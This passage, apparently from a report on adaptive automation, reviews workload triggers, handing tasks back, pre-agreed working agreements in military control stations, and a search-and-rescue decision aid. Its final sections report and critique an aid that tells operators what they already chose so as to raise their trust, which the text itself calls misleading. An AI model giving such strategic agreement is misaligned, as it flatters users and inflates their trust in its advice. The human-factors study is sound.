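In the calibration data, the software could tell easy from hard traffic about 75% of the time. Suppose a controller is overloaded for 10% of a shift and the trigger is right 75% of the time, whether or not the controller is overloaded. The aid will then be on for 7.5% of the shift when the controller needs it and for 22.5% when they don't, so three-quarters of the help will come at the wrong time. Averaging over 30 seconds should reduce these errors, but it also delays the response to a sudden overload.

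### Why one threshold is not enough

A trigger with a single threshold can keep switching the aid on and off, because the aid changes the workload that the trigger measures. Suppose the threshold is a workload of 60, the operator's workload is 70, and the aid lowers it by 20. The aid comes on and the workload drops to 50. This is below the threshold, so the aid goes off, the workload returns to 70, and the aid comes on again. Averaging the workload over 30 seconds slows the switching, but in this example the aid would still switch about every 15 seconds.

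The usual solution is to have one threshold for switching on and a lower one for switching off. If the aid comes on above 65 and goes off below 40, it will stay on when the workload drops from 70 to 50. In general, let H be the upper threshold, L the lower one and d the amount by which the aid reduces workload. Just after the aid comes on, the workload is about H − d or higher. The aid will stay on if this is above L, so the designer needs:

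H − L > d

In the example, the gap is 25 and the aid lowers workload by 20, which leaves a small margin for measurement error. If the gap is very wide, the aid stays on after the work has become light, and the operator might grow bored and inattentive. The aid turns off only when the workload without it would be below L + d, which is 60 in the example. If the designer lowered L to 10, the aid would stay on until that workload fell below 30.

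Thresholds can also be lengths of time. Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter (2018), in *Adaptive automation*, tested a backup system in a driving simulator. The system took over the steering when the driver had looked away from the screen for 1.5 seconds. It gave the steering back only after the driver had looked at the screen for 4.5 seconds in total without another long look away, so a quick glance at the road while changing a CD was not enough.

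Even so, the backup did not come on for some distracted drivers because they looked back and forth too quickly to reach 1.5 seconds. Miller's weighted tally, by contrast, changes the level of automation too easily. It starts at 4, and one slow response to an intruding aircraft adds five points, which immediately raises the level. The tally then returns to 4, and one fast response to the next intruder is enough to lower the level again.

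### Who should pull the trigger?

All these triggers leave the operator out of the decision about when automation takes over. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo expected that many operators, especially those who take pride in their manual skill, would not want a computer to decide when they need help. Automation that turns on and off unexpectedly can also be confusing. The alternative, adaptable automation, leaves the decision to the operator. This makes the system more predictable but adds the task of deciding when to use it. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe the choice as a trade-off between unpredictability and workload.

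Kidwell, Calhoun and colleagues (2012) compared the two approaches in *Adaptable and Adaptive Automation for Supervisory Control of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, and their results fit this trade-off. Operators who controlled the automation themselves had a higher workload, but they were better at detecting changes and more confident in their decisions. In Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment, the students who could choose how much explanation to see also rated their workload higher.

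The improvement in change detection is a good argument for adaptable automation, because an operator who chose the current settings is more likely to know what they are. In experiments that Ruff and Calhoun (2013) describe in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, operators assigned tasks to drones and then changed the drones' routes. They did both faster when the two had similar levels of automation than when only one was highly automated. Ruff and Calhoun think people lose track of which level applies to which task, which could cancel out the benefit of fine adjustments. A system that adjusts the levels itself seems likely to make this problem worse.

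The main objection to adaptable automation is that the operators who most need help may be the least likely to ask for it. Miller cites research showing that people find it hard to judge their own accuracy and tend to overestimate their abilities. An overloaded operator also has little attention left to notice the overload, and may put off asking for help until the current problem is solved. In the 2009 experiment, people without an aid missed more than three-quarters of the icon moves, so they could hardly have used those moves to judge their own performance.

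Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo recommend that, at least initially, the system should ask for permission to take over (management by consent) or announce that it will do so unless the operator objects (management by exception). Here the two methods apply to the division of work instead of a single action. Both take some of the operator's attention when the operator is already overloaded. In emergencies that threaten the crew, they would let the system act without permission. They also suggest that operators set the conditions for automation before a mission, when they have time to think. Later designers developed this idea into detailed agreements.

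### Handing the task back

When a temporary aid switches off, people often do the task worse than if they had been doing it all along. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, summarize a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which found that as automation does more of the work, routine performance improves and workload falls, but situation awareness gets worse, and so does performance when the person has to take over. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

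Griffiths and colleagues tested this kind of automation with 204 students in a simulated air traffic control task. For half of them, the automation highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided whether the two would come too close. For the other half, the automation detected and resolved the conflicts itself. In both groups it missed six of the 30 conflicts, which the student had to notice and resolve.

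Students whose automation normally resolved conflicts took 12.1 seconds longer to deal with the ones it missed. A jet flying at a typical speed of 510 knots covers about 1.7 nautical miles in that time, a third of the minimum distance between aircraft in the simulation. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many missed conflicts they resolved. The students trusted the more powerful automation more, but it did not lower their workload significantly.

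The students also reported their workload, fatigue and trust every three minutes. A student was 1.75 times less likely to resolve a missed conflict for each point, on a ten-point scale, that their workload rose above their own average. The figure for fatigue was 1.4. This supports waiting for a quiet period before returning a task to the operator. However, several effects of fatigue and trust from the team's earlier study did not appear again, so basing a trigger on these numbers would be risky.

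Besides the backup system, Cabrall and colleagues had their 31 drivers try a system that normally steered the car but gave the steering back when the driver looked away for 1.5 seconds. Carmakers commonly returned control to inattentive drivers, despite the bad timing, to discourage overreliance. The lane was 5 metres wide, so a car whose centre was more than 2.5 metres from the middle of the lane had crossed the line.

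| | Driver steers | Backup takes over when driver looks away | Driver has to take over when looking away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of largest distance from lane centre | 2.49 m | 1.67 m | 3.14 m |
| Median workload rating | 46.7% | 31.7% | 46.7% |
| Drivers who preferred it | 8 | 22 | 1 |

The backup was clearly better than the forced handover, but drivers looked away more when they had it, which is sensible only if the backup never fails. In the experiment it always worked, on an empty road at a constant speed. The forced handover may have looked worse than necessary because the simulated wheels jumped to match the steering wheel, which was not always centred when the driver regained control.

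A takeover saves time only if it lasts long enough to make up for the time the operator needs to pick up the task again. Suppose an aid saves the operator 10 seconds of work per minute, and picking up the task again takes 25 seconds. The aid has to stay on for two and a half minutes just to make up for that time, which is another reason to avoid frequent switching. In the 2009 experiment, operators never had to pick up the task again, because the aid stayed on until the end of the mission.

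### An agent that can act, suggest or ask

An agent can look at what needs doing and who is in a position to do it, instead of measuring the operator's workload. *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration in a Shared Workspace* (2024) describes a test of this approach in a computer game where a person and a simulated robot sorted deliveries of books and documents in an office. Only the person could pick up documents, and only the robot could pick up the labels for them. Either could answer the door, but the person could see only part of the room and often missed the doorbell symbol.

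The 50 participants were split evenly among five versions of the robot, and each person played three eight-minute games. Participants could always give the robot commands in every version, and the more independent versions could question a command once before obeying it.

| When the robot saw a better option, it | Mean team score | Mean commands per game |
|---|---|---|
| Did nothing | 206.0 | 30 |
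| Asked what to do | 197.4 | 31 |
| Suggested the option and waited | 203.3 | 19 |
| Acted and told the person | 210.9 | 16 |
| Chose between these responses | 220.0 | 17.5 |

The adaptive robot in the last row followed rules based on earlier work and a pilot study. For example, it brought a label if it was confident which colour the person needed, and asked if it was not. In the pilot study, a robot that always acted sometimes brought the wrong colour, which confused and frustrated people. Participants also disliked suggestions to do what they were already planning.

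The adaptive robot's team had the highest mean score, but none of the differences in score were significant. It beat the team whose robot always acted by 9 points, while scores within each group typically varied by about 36 points. A study would need roughly 250 independent games per group to detect such a small difference reliably. Participants rated the adaptive robot as the most intelligent.

The one clear difference in the work itself was that teams accepted significantly more deliveries with the adaptive robot and the robot that always acted than with the other three. Accepting deliveries was a good task for the robot to take without approval because it could see the doorbell when the person could not, the offer expired if nobody answered, and accepting a box did not interrupt the person.

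## A task manager that follows rules agreed in advance

The designers of the office game decided when the robot could act without asking. A military operator may want to decide this personally, before a mission starts. The software then needs a list of the operator's tasks and clear limits on what it may do with each one.

IMPACT, a prototype US military control station, was built around such a list. One operator used it to direct uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and boats in a simulated defence of a base. Its task manager, described in *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface for Unmanned Vehicle* (Frost, Ruff and Behymer, 2022), showed tasks as a row of icons ordered by priority. Each icon's outline showed whether the task belonged to the operator, a teammate or both. Clicking the icon opened the message that had triggered the task, the remaining steps, and a control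 for passing a step to the teammate.

### From a chat message to a task

Many of an operator's tasks start as a line of chat. IMPACT's task manager searched the chat for text patterns that signalled a familiar kind of task and added the task to the list. The operator could also add tasks and delete any that the software had created by mistake. The designers wanted the software to learn from these corrections, but an operator under pressure may not take the time to make them.

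To divide a task, the software needs a description of its parts, so the designers defined each task as a choice of methods and each method as a set of smaller tasks. Suppose the task is to check a truck that has stopped near the gate. One method is to ask a guard to look, and another is to send a drone. Sending a drone means choosing it, planning its route, studying the pictures and reporting back. The agent can do the first two steps and leave the pictures to the operator, so neither has to take on the whole task.

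### Urgency and spare attention

The designers planned to judge how busy the operator was partly by counting missed deadlines. Suppose the operator has four tasks that take 40 seconds each and are due in 60, 90, 120 and 180 seconds. The operator can finish them all on time by doing them in that order. Then a fifth 40-second task arrives, due in 100 seconds. If the operator still works in order of deadline, the last three tasks will all be late.

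The agent can prevent this by taking only the task due in 60 seconds, which lets the operator finish the other four on time. If it instead takes the one due in 180 seconds, two of the others will still be late.

The agent also has to consider how much worse it would do the task than the operator would. When there was little to do, the designers wanted to leave tasks with the operator, even those the software could do, to maintain the operator's situation awareness. When the operator fell behind, the agent would take more tasks. The designers had not yet found the right balance when they described the method in 2015.

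A Dutch naval system estimated workload in more detail. De Greef and Arciszewski, in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, organized the work around "tracks", the ships and aircraft that a warship's sensors detect. An officer has to work out what each track is, whose side it is on and whether it is a threat. The software made the same judgments in parallel and stored them separately, which allowed four levels of automation:

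| Level | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Advice | Shows its judgment if the officer asks |
| Consent | Alerts the officer when their judgments differ |
| Veto | Acts on its own judgment and tells the officer, who can step in |
| System | Takes over the task entirely |

(Despite its name, the "consent" level is a kind of suggestion, not management by consent.)

The software estimated workload from the number of tracks, how many of them were ambiguous, how many times the officer and software disagreed, and how long the officer took to respond to alerts. A test with eight members of the Royal Netherlands Navy showed why it needed several measures. In runs without the adaptive aid, smuggling scenarios contained more ambiguous tracks than conventional warfare scenarios. Participants responded more slowly and left more tracks unexamined in the smuggling scenarios, but did not rate their workload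 higher. De Greef and Arciszewski think the participants kept the work manageable by watching a smaller area around the ship. One participant admitted that he should often have given the maximum rating, since he had not finished the work.

A person may also leave alerts unanswered for reasons other than overload. In the harder scenarios, warfare officers left more alerts waiting than their assistants did. The researchers attribute this to training, in which assistants learn to build a complete picture while officers learn to concentrate on possible threats. An agent that treated every unanswered alert as a sign of overload could take work from an officer who was setting priorities correctly.

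In a test with eight naval officers, performance was clearly better with the adaptive aid than without it, while ratings of workload and trust did not differ. *Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model* reports an efficiency effect of 60% overall and 65% in the more complicated scenarios. The effects are large, and trained officers are more convincing participants than students. But eight people is a very small sample, and the test compared performance with and without the whole aid, so it can't show which rules helped.

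### Dividing the work by role

Frost and colleagues describe an Air Force study in which 24 people used IMPACT's task manager, half with a human teammate and half with an autonomous one. Each teammate had their own set of vehicles. Everyone completed four 30-minute missions, covering two levels of complexity and two ways of dividing the work. Depending on the mission, the operator supervised the teammate or the two divided the work according to their roles in the team.

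Teams did better on every measure and had a lower workload when they divided the work by role, probably in part because the operator had fewer allocations to make during the mission. Teams with a human teammate performed no differently from teams with an autonomous one, although with 12 participants in each group the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Participants with a human teammate communicated more and rated the teammate higher for trust and reliability.

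All the participants had the task manager, so the study does not show how much it contributed. They rated its overall look and feel at 4.38 out of 5 and the clarity of their next steps at 4.42, but they wanted to see progress and the division of tasks without opening a separate window. In response, Frost and colleagues designed a version that shows progress under each icon and gives each teammate a column. It hides the teammates' columns until the operator asks for them, because participants disagreed about whether to show them all the time.

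### Calling a play

Roles don't specify how an operator starts a particular job. For this, IMPACT used a playbook, a set of named plans like those of a sports team. The operator called a play, such as air surveillance of a certain building, and the software filled in the details. One program recommended a vehicle based on travel time and fuel, another planned a route around no-fly zones, and a third warned the operator if the vehicle was going to be late.

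In the search for the lost person, the operator could call "search the ravine" and let the agent choose the drone and route. The operator still decides where to search, and this takes much less time than planning the flight by hand.

A play starts only when the operator calls it, so a playbook alone does nothing if an alarm goes off while the operator is looking elsewhere. The operator may also need a plan that isn't in the playbook, such as using one drone to relay the radio signal of another that is behind a hill.

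### A sample working agreement

A working agreement lets the agent start some tasks itself. Before the mission, the operator states what the agent may do alone, what needs approval and what is off limits. Air traffic control centres use similar letters of agreement to set out how they hand aircraft over to one another, so controllers don't have to negotiate every flight.

IMPACT's designers planned for such agreements to govern how the task manager assigned work. This invented example covers three tasks in the defence of a base:

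| Task | Agent may do alone | Needs approval | Off limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about vehicles | Give position and fuel | Promise an arrival time | Describe what the cameras show |
| Check a fence alarm | Choose a drone and plan its route | Send the drone | Use the drone watching the harbour |
| Deal with an unknown boat | Display its course and speed | Send a radio warning | Label it hostile |

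The operator also has to decide what the agent does when a request goes unanswered. In this agreement, the agent repeats the request with a sound after 20 seconds and keeps waiting. Friday's five-minute time-out shows how much harm a careless choice can do.

Now suppose that the operator is studying pictures of an unknown boat when a busy minute begins:

| Second | Event | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
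| 5 | A guard asks how much fuel drone 3 has | Answers and marks the task as done |
| 12 | An alarm goes off at the north fence | Rules out the nearest drone, which is watching the harbour, and asks to send drone 2 |
| 32 | The operator has not replied | Repeats the request with a sound |
| 38 | The operator approves | Sends drone 2 |
| 45 | The boat turns towards the pier | Moves the boat to the top of the list, displays its new course and asks to send a warning |
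| 50 | The operator approves | Sends the radio warning |
| 55 | A guard asks what the boat's crew are doing | Leaves the question for the operator |

If the operator would have needed 10 seconds to answer the fuel question and 25 to plan the drone's flight, the agent has saved 35 seconds of work. Approving the flight takes perhaps 4 seconds, so the operator has 31 more seconds for the boat. But drone 2 left 26 seconds later than it could have. After the mission, the operator might decide that the agent can send a drone to the north fence without approval.

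### Which approvals to give in advance

Setting a rule takes time, and an agent that acts alone will sometimes make a mistake that the operator would have caught. Let s be the seconds needed to set the rule, n the number of times the task comes up, a the seconds each approval takes, e the chance of such a mistake, and L the seconds needed to put it right. Giving approval in advance saves time if:

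n(a − eL) > s

Suppose setting the rule takes 60 seconds, each approval takes 6 seconds, and 1% of the agent's actions are mistakes that take five minutes to correct. Each use of the rule then saves 6 − 3 = 3 seconds on average, so the rule saves time overall only if the task comes up more than 20 times. If 2% of the agent's actions are mistakes, the rule never saves time.

The formula is too strict in one respect, because a minute spent on rules before a mission may matter much less than a minute during it. It is also too lenient if a mistake could kill someone, since no amount of saved time makes up for a death. The agreement should therefore depend on how much harm the agent could do as well as how often it needs approval.

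### Taking control at the last moment

Some emergencies leave no time to ask for approval. Suppose a fighter aircraft is 900 metres above the ground and descending at 150 metres per second, and pulling out of the dive takes 600 metres of height. The pull-up has to start within (900 − 600) / 150 = 2 seconds. A distracted pilot may need longer than that to read a request for approval, and an unconscious pilot cannot answer it.

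The automatic ground collision avoidance system on some American fighters deals with this case. It takes control only when a crash is imminent, flies the aircraft away from the ground and then returns control at once. Taking over this late avoids needless interruptions. In the example, a system that acted with five seconds to spare would take over at 1,350 metres and interrupt many pilots who were diving on purpose and about to pull up.

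The Dutch naval system had a similar safety net, separate from its response to general overload. It would act if, for example, the crew had not engaged a hostile missile before it came within a certain distance, or had not identified a track at a critical range. De Greef and Arciszewski pointed out that officers who miss such a case are not necessarily overloaded. They may be concentrating on something else, or putting off a decision with serious consequences.

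*A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* (Midwood, 2026) proposes setting the limits of an agent's authority in advance for each type of scenario. One program would estimate the pilot's condition from bodily signals and behaviour but could not give commands. A second would manage the flight and could act only within certified limits. Weak evidence that the pilot is struggling would lead only to closer monitoring. Strong evidence and severe consequences could justify recommending a transfer of tasks or taking an emergency action that the rules already permit.

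Midwood wants the cockpit to show clearly whether the system is advising, waiting for consent or acting in an emergency. Midwood also warns that a sudden takeover could make pilots less willing to rely on the system later. The framework still needs testing in simulators and aircraft.

Ground collision is also an unusually easy case for a rule made in advance. The aircraft can measure its height and speed, almost every pilot wants the same outcome, and the takeover is very short. A task manager has to interpret chat messages and may keep a task for several minutes, so success in preventing ground collisions is weak evidence that a task manager would work.

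### When the agreement is wrong

IMPACT's designers expected working agreements to increase trust by making the agent more predictable. An operator who knows that the agent will never use the harbour drone for a fence alarm doesn't have to keep checking. By contrast, Mobility Engineering Technology's *Dynamically Managing Task Allocation Between Humans and Machines in Surveillance Operations* describes an "Autonomous Manager" that reallocates an analyst's tasks according to performance and physiological signals, which are much harder for the analyst to anticipate.

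But an agent can follow an agreement exactly and still do harm. If the question about drone 3's fuel came from an intruder who had stolen a guard's password, the agent would answer it and also give the drone's position. The rules can also be too strict. If armed people were climbing the north fence and the harbour was empty, the base would need the drone that the agent is not allowed to use.

A sensible precaution is to make the agent ask about anything the agreement does not cover. The agent would then ask about a request to relay a radio signal, which matches none of the three tasks. It would miss the stolen password, because the message looks like an ordinary question. To catch it, the agent would have to recognize that the situation was new, and a fixed list of rules does not enable it to do that.

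The designers also included an override that lets the operator take full control, whatever the agreement allows. The agent then does only what the operator orders. The override would release the harbour drone in seconds, if the operator had noticed the people at the fence. The designers warned that an override may lead people to trust the agent too little, and an operator who uses it constantly will lose most of the benefit of the agreement.

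Careless choices may be a more common problem than unforeseen events. In the MIT drone experiment, the dial's starting value strongly influenced the settings operators chose. Operators would have to make far more choices for an agreement with 30 tasks than for one dial, and many would probably accept the manufacturer's suggestions. The users of the Electric Elves added only ten constraints in total, although they knew their own meetings well.

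Ready-made sets of rules could save effort, but the rules in each set have to be compatible. A rule to send the nearest drone to every alarm conflicts with a rule to keep one drone over the harbour, and the operator may discover this only when an alarm goes off. *Designing by Degree*, which concerns uncrewed naval vessels, proposes reusable patterns for dividing work between people and automation, and notes that building coherent sets of them is still difficult.

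None of the experiments with IMPACT or the Dutch system compared operators who had a working agreement with operators who did not. The Dutch results support automation that adapts to workload, and the Air Force results support dividing work by role, but the case for the agreements themselves still rests on argument. To test it, researchers could compare operators who use the same agent under an agreement they wrote, under a standard agreement, or with a requirement to approve every action. The test could include at least one event that neither agreement covered.

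## A search-and-rescue aid that predicts whether its advice will be followed

A decision aid with no authority over tasks can affect the work only through its suggestions, so its designers have to consider whether the operator will follow them. Heintzman and Williams (2021), in *A Predictive Autonomous Decision Aid for Calibrating Human-Autonomy Reliance*, describe an aid that sometimes suggests a task it ranks lower, because the operator will probably choose that task anyway. The aim is to make the operator more willing to accept its advice later.

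The aid came out of a Virginia Tech project on teams of drones and human searchers. *Balancing Collaboration and Autonomy for Multi-Robot Multi-Human Search and Rescue* (Williams, Abaid and colleagues, 2022) lists other parts of the project, including a search planner that accounts for risk, a model of how lost people behave and a backpack computer for use in the field. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes a growing literature on the same general problem, which is that people follow an algorithm's recommendations only in part.

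Each round has four steps:

1. The operator picks a task for one searcher, which may be a person or a drone, without seeing any advice.
2. The aid suggests a task, which may be the same one.
3. The operator keeps the first choice or switches to the aid's suggestion.
4. The searcher carries out the task and the team gets a reward, such as information about where the lost person might be.

### How agreement changes belief

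Heintzman and Williams assume that the operator has a belief about the aid's capability, and that this belief changes after every suggestion:

B(n) = B(n − 1) + b₁[C(n − 1) − B(n − 1)] + A b₂[1 − B(n − 1)]

B(n) is the belief at step n and C is the aid's true capability. The b₁ term moves the belief towards C, and b₁ is larger when the display shows the aid's capability more clearly. The b₂ term is the agreement bias. A is 1 if the aid agreed with the operator's first choice and −1 if it disagreed, so agreement raises the belief and disagreement lowers it.

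Suppose that the operator's belief about the aid's capability is 0.50, the true capability is 0.70, and both weights are 0.03. The first term adds 0.03 × 0.20 = 0.006. The agreement term adds 0.03 × 0.50 = 0.015 if the aid agrees with the operator, which brings the belief to 0.521, and subtracts the same amount if it disagrees, which brings the belief to 0.491. Disagreement therefore lowers the operator's belief even though the aid is better than the operator thinks, and even if its advice was right.

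The belief feeds into a preference for relying on the aid:

P(n) = (1 − s)P(n − 1) + sB(n) + ε(n)

Here ε is random noise and s is a number between 0 and 1. The operator follows the aid if P(n) is at or above a threshold θ, and otherwise keeps the first choice. Because part of the old preference carries over, reliance has inertia. Suppose the preference also starts at 0.50, the threshold is 0.60, there is no noise, and the aid agrees every time. The operator then starts to rely on the aid after seven agreements if s = 0.5, and after thirteen if s = 0.1.

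A larger s therefore means less inertia, although Heintzman and Williams describe it as meaning more. This discrepancy makes it hard to interpret the differences they report between operators with high and low s.

### From a juice plant to a search

The equations come from Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*. Decision field theory is a mathematical account of how a preference builds up while a person considers the options. Gao and Lee extended it to a series of decisions, where the result of each choice affects the next. They compared their model with data from 24 people who ran a simulated orange juice plant and could switch between automatic and manual control as faults occurred. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in how much people used the automatic control. Gao and Lee chose some of the model's settings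 to fit these data, and they wanted to see it tested on other kinds of task.

Heintzman and Williams added the agreement bias but left out self-confidence. In Gao and Lee's model, an operator's preference for automation is trust minus self-confidence, so an operator who trusts the automation may still prefer manual control. Without self-confidence, Heintzman and Williams's model cannot distinguish a veteran of mountain searches from a first-day volunteer who has the same belief in the aid.

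Gao and Lee also used two thresholds, one for switching to automatic control and a lower one for switching back. This matched the behavior of their participants, who usually stayed with one kind of control for a whole four-minute trial. With a single threshold, noise can make a simulated operator start and stop relying on the aid much more often, just as the workload aid kept turning itself on and off.

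Heintzman and Williams also assumed that the operator can always see the aid's capability, a simplification that matters more in a real search. In Gao and Lee's earlier simulations, operators who could see the automation's capability only while using it took longer to return to it after a fault, because they had no way to find out that it had recovered. An operator who rejects "drone 2 to the ravine" may likewise never learn what drone 2 would have found there.

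### The best task or the predicted one

Since the aid cannot observe the operator's preference, it runs its own copy of the reliance model to estimate whether the operator will follow its next suggestion. If it expects the operator to follow, it suggests the task with the best expected result. Otherwise, it suggests the task it predicts the operator has chosen.

Suppose the aid ranks the ravine first and the operator has picked the meadow. If the operator is going to ignore the aid, the drone will go to the meadow whatever the aid suggests. Suggesting the ravine will lower the operator's belief because it disagrees with their choice, while suggesting the meadow will raise it. *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022) supports part of this reasoning, since very few people in its experiment changed their decision after a machine agreed with them.

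The reasoning is weaker if the aid is unsure whether the operator will ignore it. Suppose the ravine is worth 10, the meadow is worth 6, and there is a 15% chance that the operator would follow advice to search the ravine. Suggesting the meadow then loses 0.15 × 4 = 0.6 on average. If agreeing with the operator makes them 2 percentage points more likely to follow the aid in each later decision, and half of those decisions offer a gain of 4, the team gains an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.04 per decision. It needs 15 more decisions to recover the loss. The aid does not make this comparison, so it applies the same rule to the last decision of a search as to the first.

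Heintzman and Williams predicted the operator's choice with a long short-term memory network, a kind of neural network suited to sequences. The network used the operator's recent choices and the details of the current options, and was right about 80% of the time. An aid that had access to the first choice before making its suggestion would not need the network.

The aid also has to learn how each operator behaves, which it does by approximate Bayesian computation. It simulates many operators with different values of b₁, b₂, s and θ, keeps the values that produce a pattern of reliance close to the real operator's, and uses them in its copy of the model. The method works with almost any model of reliance because the designer does not have to derive a formula for how likely each pattern is.

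However, the aid updated its estimates only after every 250 decisions, and a search for one lost person could easily end before the first update. In the simulations, the aid started with a slightly altered version of the operator's true values, which nobody would know for a real operator.

### Gambles in place of searches

The test data came from a 2018 competition to predict human choices. In it, 926 people each played 30 games and chose between two gambles 25 times per game, making about 694,000 choices in total. In one game, option A had a 25% chance of paying 3 and option B had a 20% chance of paying 4. After each choice, people saw what both options had paid. Heintzman and Williams treated the two gambles as two search tasks, such as a fast search that might miss the person and a slower, more careful one.

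They defined the aid's capability as the probability that the better gamble would pay more than the other over the rest of the game. In the example, B pays slightly more on average, 0.80 per choice against 0.75, but because of luck it comes out ahead over 25 choices only about 52% of the time, so the aid's capability starts at about 0.52. This figure describes how clear the choice is, not how good the software is. It stays the same when the aid suggests the operator's predicted choice instead of the better gamble, so the simulated operators learn about a capability that the aid is not using.

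The simulations used real people's first choices, but the equations determined whether each operator then followed the aid. Heintzman and Williams compared their aid with one that always suggested the better gamble. Their abstract instead describes the comparison aid as one that only suggests predicted choices. They tested nine combinations of s and b₂ at each of three thresholds. The table shows the percentage by which their aid increased mean reliance.

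| Threshold for relying | Smallest gain | Average gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2% | 5.9% | 7.8% |
| 0.6 | 7.0% | 9.4% | 11.6% |
| 0.7 | 8.0% | 18.6% | 28.3% |

The gains tended to be larger among operators who were reluctant to rely on the aid, where designers would most want them. But a large percentage gain can be a small absolute change if reliance starts low. For example, an increase in reliance from 20% to 25.6% of decisions is a 28% gain, but only 5.6 percentage points.

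No person used the aid, and the simulated operators followed the same equations the aid used to predict them. The results therefore show that the policy works if the reliance model is correct. Heintzman and Williams argued that the settings they tried covered a wide range of human operators. That range helps if real people differ only in their values of b₁, b₂, s and θ, but not if they respond to advice in ways the equations leave out, for example by losing patience with an aid that only ever agrees with them.

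### More reliance than the aid deserves

Heintzman and Williams aimed to maximize the team's total reward, but they reported the operator's reliance on the aid and a measure they called performance. Performance counted how often the aid correctly predicted both whether the operator would rely on it and, if not, what the operator would choose. Neither measure shows whether the team chose better gambles.

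An aid that always suggested the operator's predicted choice would probably have increased reliance even more. It would agree with the operator about 80% of the time, so the operator's belief in it would rise even though it contributed nothing. We therefore cannot use mean reliance to tell such an aid from a good one.

Increased reliance may also be poorly calibrated. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes a more suitable standard, comparing a team's results with the best anyone could achieve by combining the person's prediction with the AI's recommendation. By this standard, an operator who relies on the aid more often may be doing worse.

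The agreement bias makes good calibration unlikely even within the model. If both weights are equal and the aid agrees in a share p of decisions, the operator's belief settles on average at:

B = (C + 2p − 1) / 2p

With a true capability of 0.70, the belief settles at the following values:

| Share of decisions in which the aid agrees | Belief |
|---|---|
| 40% | 0.63 |
| 50% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.81 |
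| 100% | 0.85 |

The belief is accurate only if the aid agrees half the time. An operator with a threshold of 0.75 would rely on an aid that always agreed, but rarely on an equally capable one that agreed half the time.

Heintzman and Williams noted that an aid could increase reliance by displaying a capability higher than the true one, and rejected this because it would undermine their goal of appropriate reliance. But constant agreement can also lead an operator to believe that a capability of 0.70 is 0.85, so the aid can cause the same error without displaying a false number.

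They also wrote that always matching the operator's choice may not be best, and that an aid might need to reduce reliance if the operator was using it unsafely. The aid currently has a way to increase reliance but no deliberate way to reduce it. Their method could in principle add one, for example by having the aid disagree more often, but they left this to future work because of the limits of the data and the requirements for testing with people.

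A later study, *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026), did report the accuracy of the team's decisions. It combined two image classifiers, one trained to match people's answers on images where they were confident and the other trained to be correct on images where they were unsure. For each image, the software showed the advice of whichever classifier was more confident. The images showed everyday objects, which people usually recognize, and dog breeds, which they often confuse.

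| Source of advice | Accuracy of the team's decisions |
|---|---|
| No advice | 65.1% |
| Classifier trained to match people | 60.7% |
| Ordinary classifier | 69.1% |
| The two specialized classifiers combined | 75.1% |

Selective agreement can improve decisions as well as reliance, at least in a simulation. But a classifier trained only to agree made the team less accurate than people working alone (second row). Amin and colleagues also simulated reliance, and assumed that confident people always keep their own answer. Under that assumption, agreeing with confident people does no harm. If a confident operator would sometimes listen, agreement loses the chance to correct a mistake.

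### Do people trust advisers who agree?

Good experimental evidence supports the agreement bias itself. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018), Pescetelli and Yeung asked 46 people which of two briefly displayed boxes contained more dots. Participants answered, heard the opinion of one of four virtual advisers, and could then change their answer. Two advisers were designed to be right about 80% of the time and two about 60%. In each pair, one agreed with the participant about 80% of the time and the other about 60%.

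Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong. They trusted accurate advisers more, but they also trusted agreeing advisers more, even when accuracy was equal. Participants without the tone also rated agreeing advisers as more trustworthy, but accuracy had no significant effect on their ratings and only a small effect on how far they changed their answers. One of the advisers they heard was slightly more likely to agree with a wrong answer than with a right one, so its agreement should have made them less confident.

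This matters in a search because operators rarely get feedback. An operator who finds a meadow empty still doesn't know whether the ravine would have been a better choice. Operators may therefore judge an aid mainly by how often it agrees with them. That would make the policy effective, but it would also make a poor aid hard to notice.

Another of Pescetelli and Yeung's experiments suggests that the timing of agreement matters. All the advisers had the same overall accuracy and rate of agreement, but one agreed more often when participants were confident and another when they were unsure. Participants who received feedback trusted the second of these advisers significantly more than the first. Those who received no feedback rated the first highest. Heintzman and Williams's equation gives every agreement the same weight, so it doesn't account for this difference.

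The virtual advisers had human faces and voices, and the task was much simpler than planning a search. But *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) reports a similar pattern with a robot. People agreed more often with a robot that learned about them and adapted to them than with robots that did not adapt. They also trusted it more and were more willing to rely on it.

### When agreement is not evidence

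People normally treat agreement from an independent source as a reason for confidence. Suppose that the operator thinks there is a 60% chance that the meadow is the better of two areas, and that the aid is right 70% of the time. If the aid chose the meadow independently, its agreement should raise the operator's estimate to:

0.6 × 0.7 / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3) ≈ 78%

If the aid only repeats the predicted choice, it will agree equally often whether the choice is right or wrong, and the estimate should stay at 60%. An operator who doesn't know this will be too confident that the meadow is the right choice and may search it for too long. The operator may also examine the advice less closely. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier evidence that people scrutinize an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion.

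Strategic agreement is therefore misleading if the operator assumes that the aid always suggests the task it rates best. A designer could reply that the operator would have ignored the better advice anyway, and that a small deception now may lead to a better search later. Human colleagues also choose which disagreements are worth having, but they can let a bad choice pass without recommending it, and this aid cannot. A designer could tell operators about the policy in advance, but they would then have good reason to discount the aid's agreement, which would remove much of the benefit.

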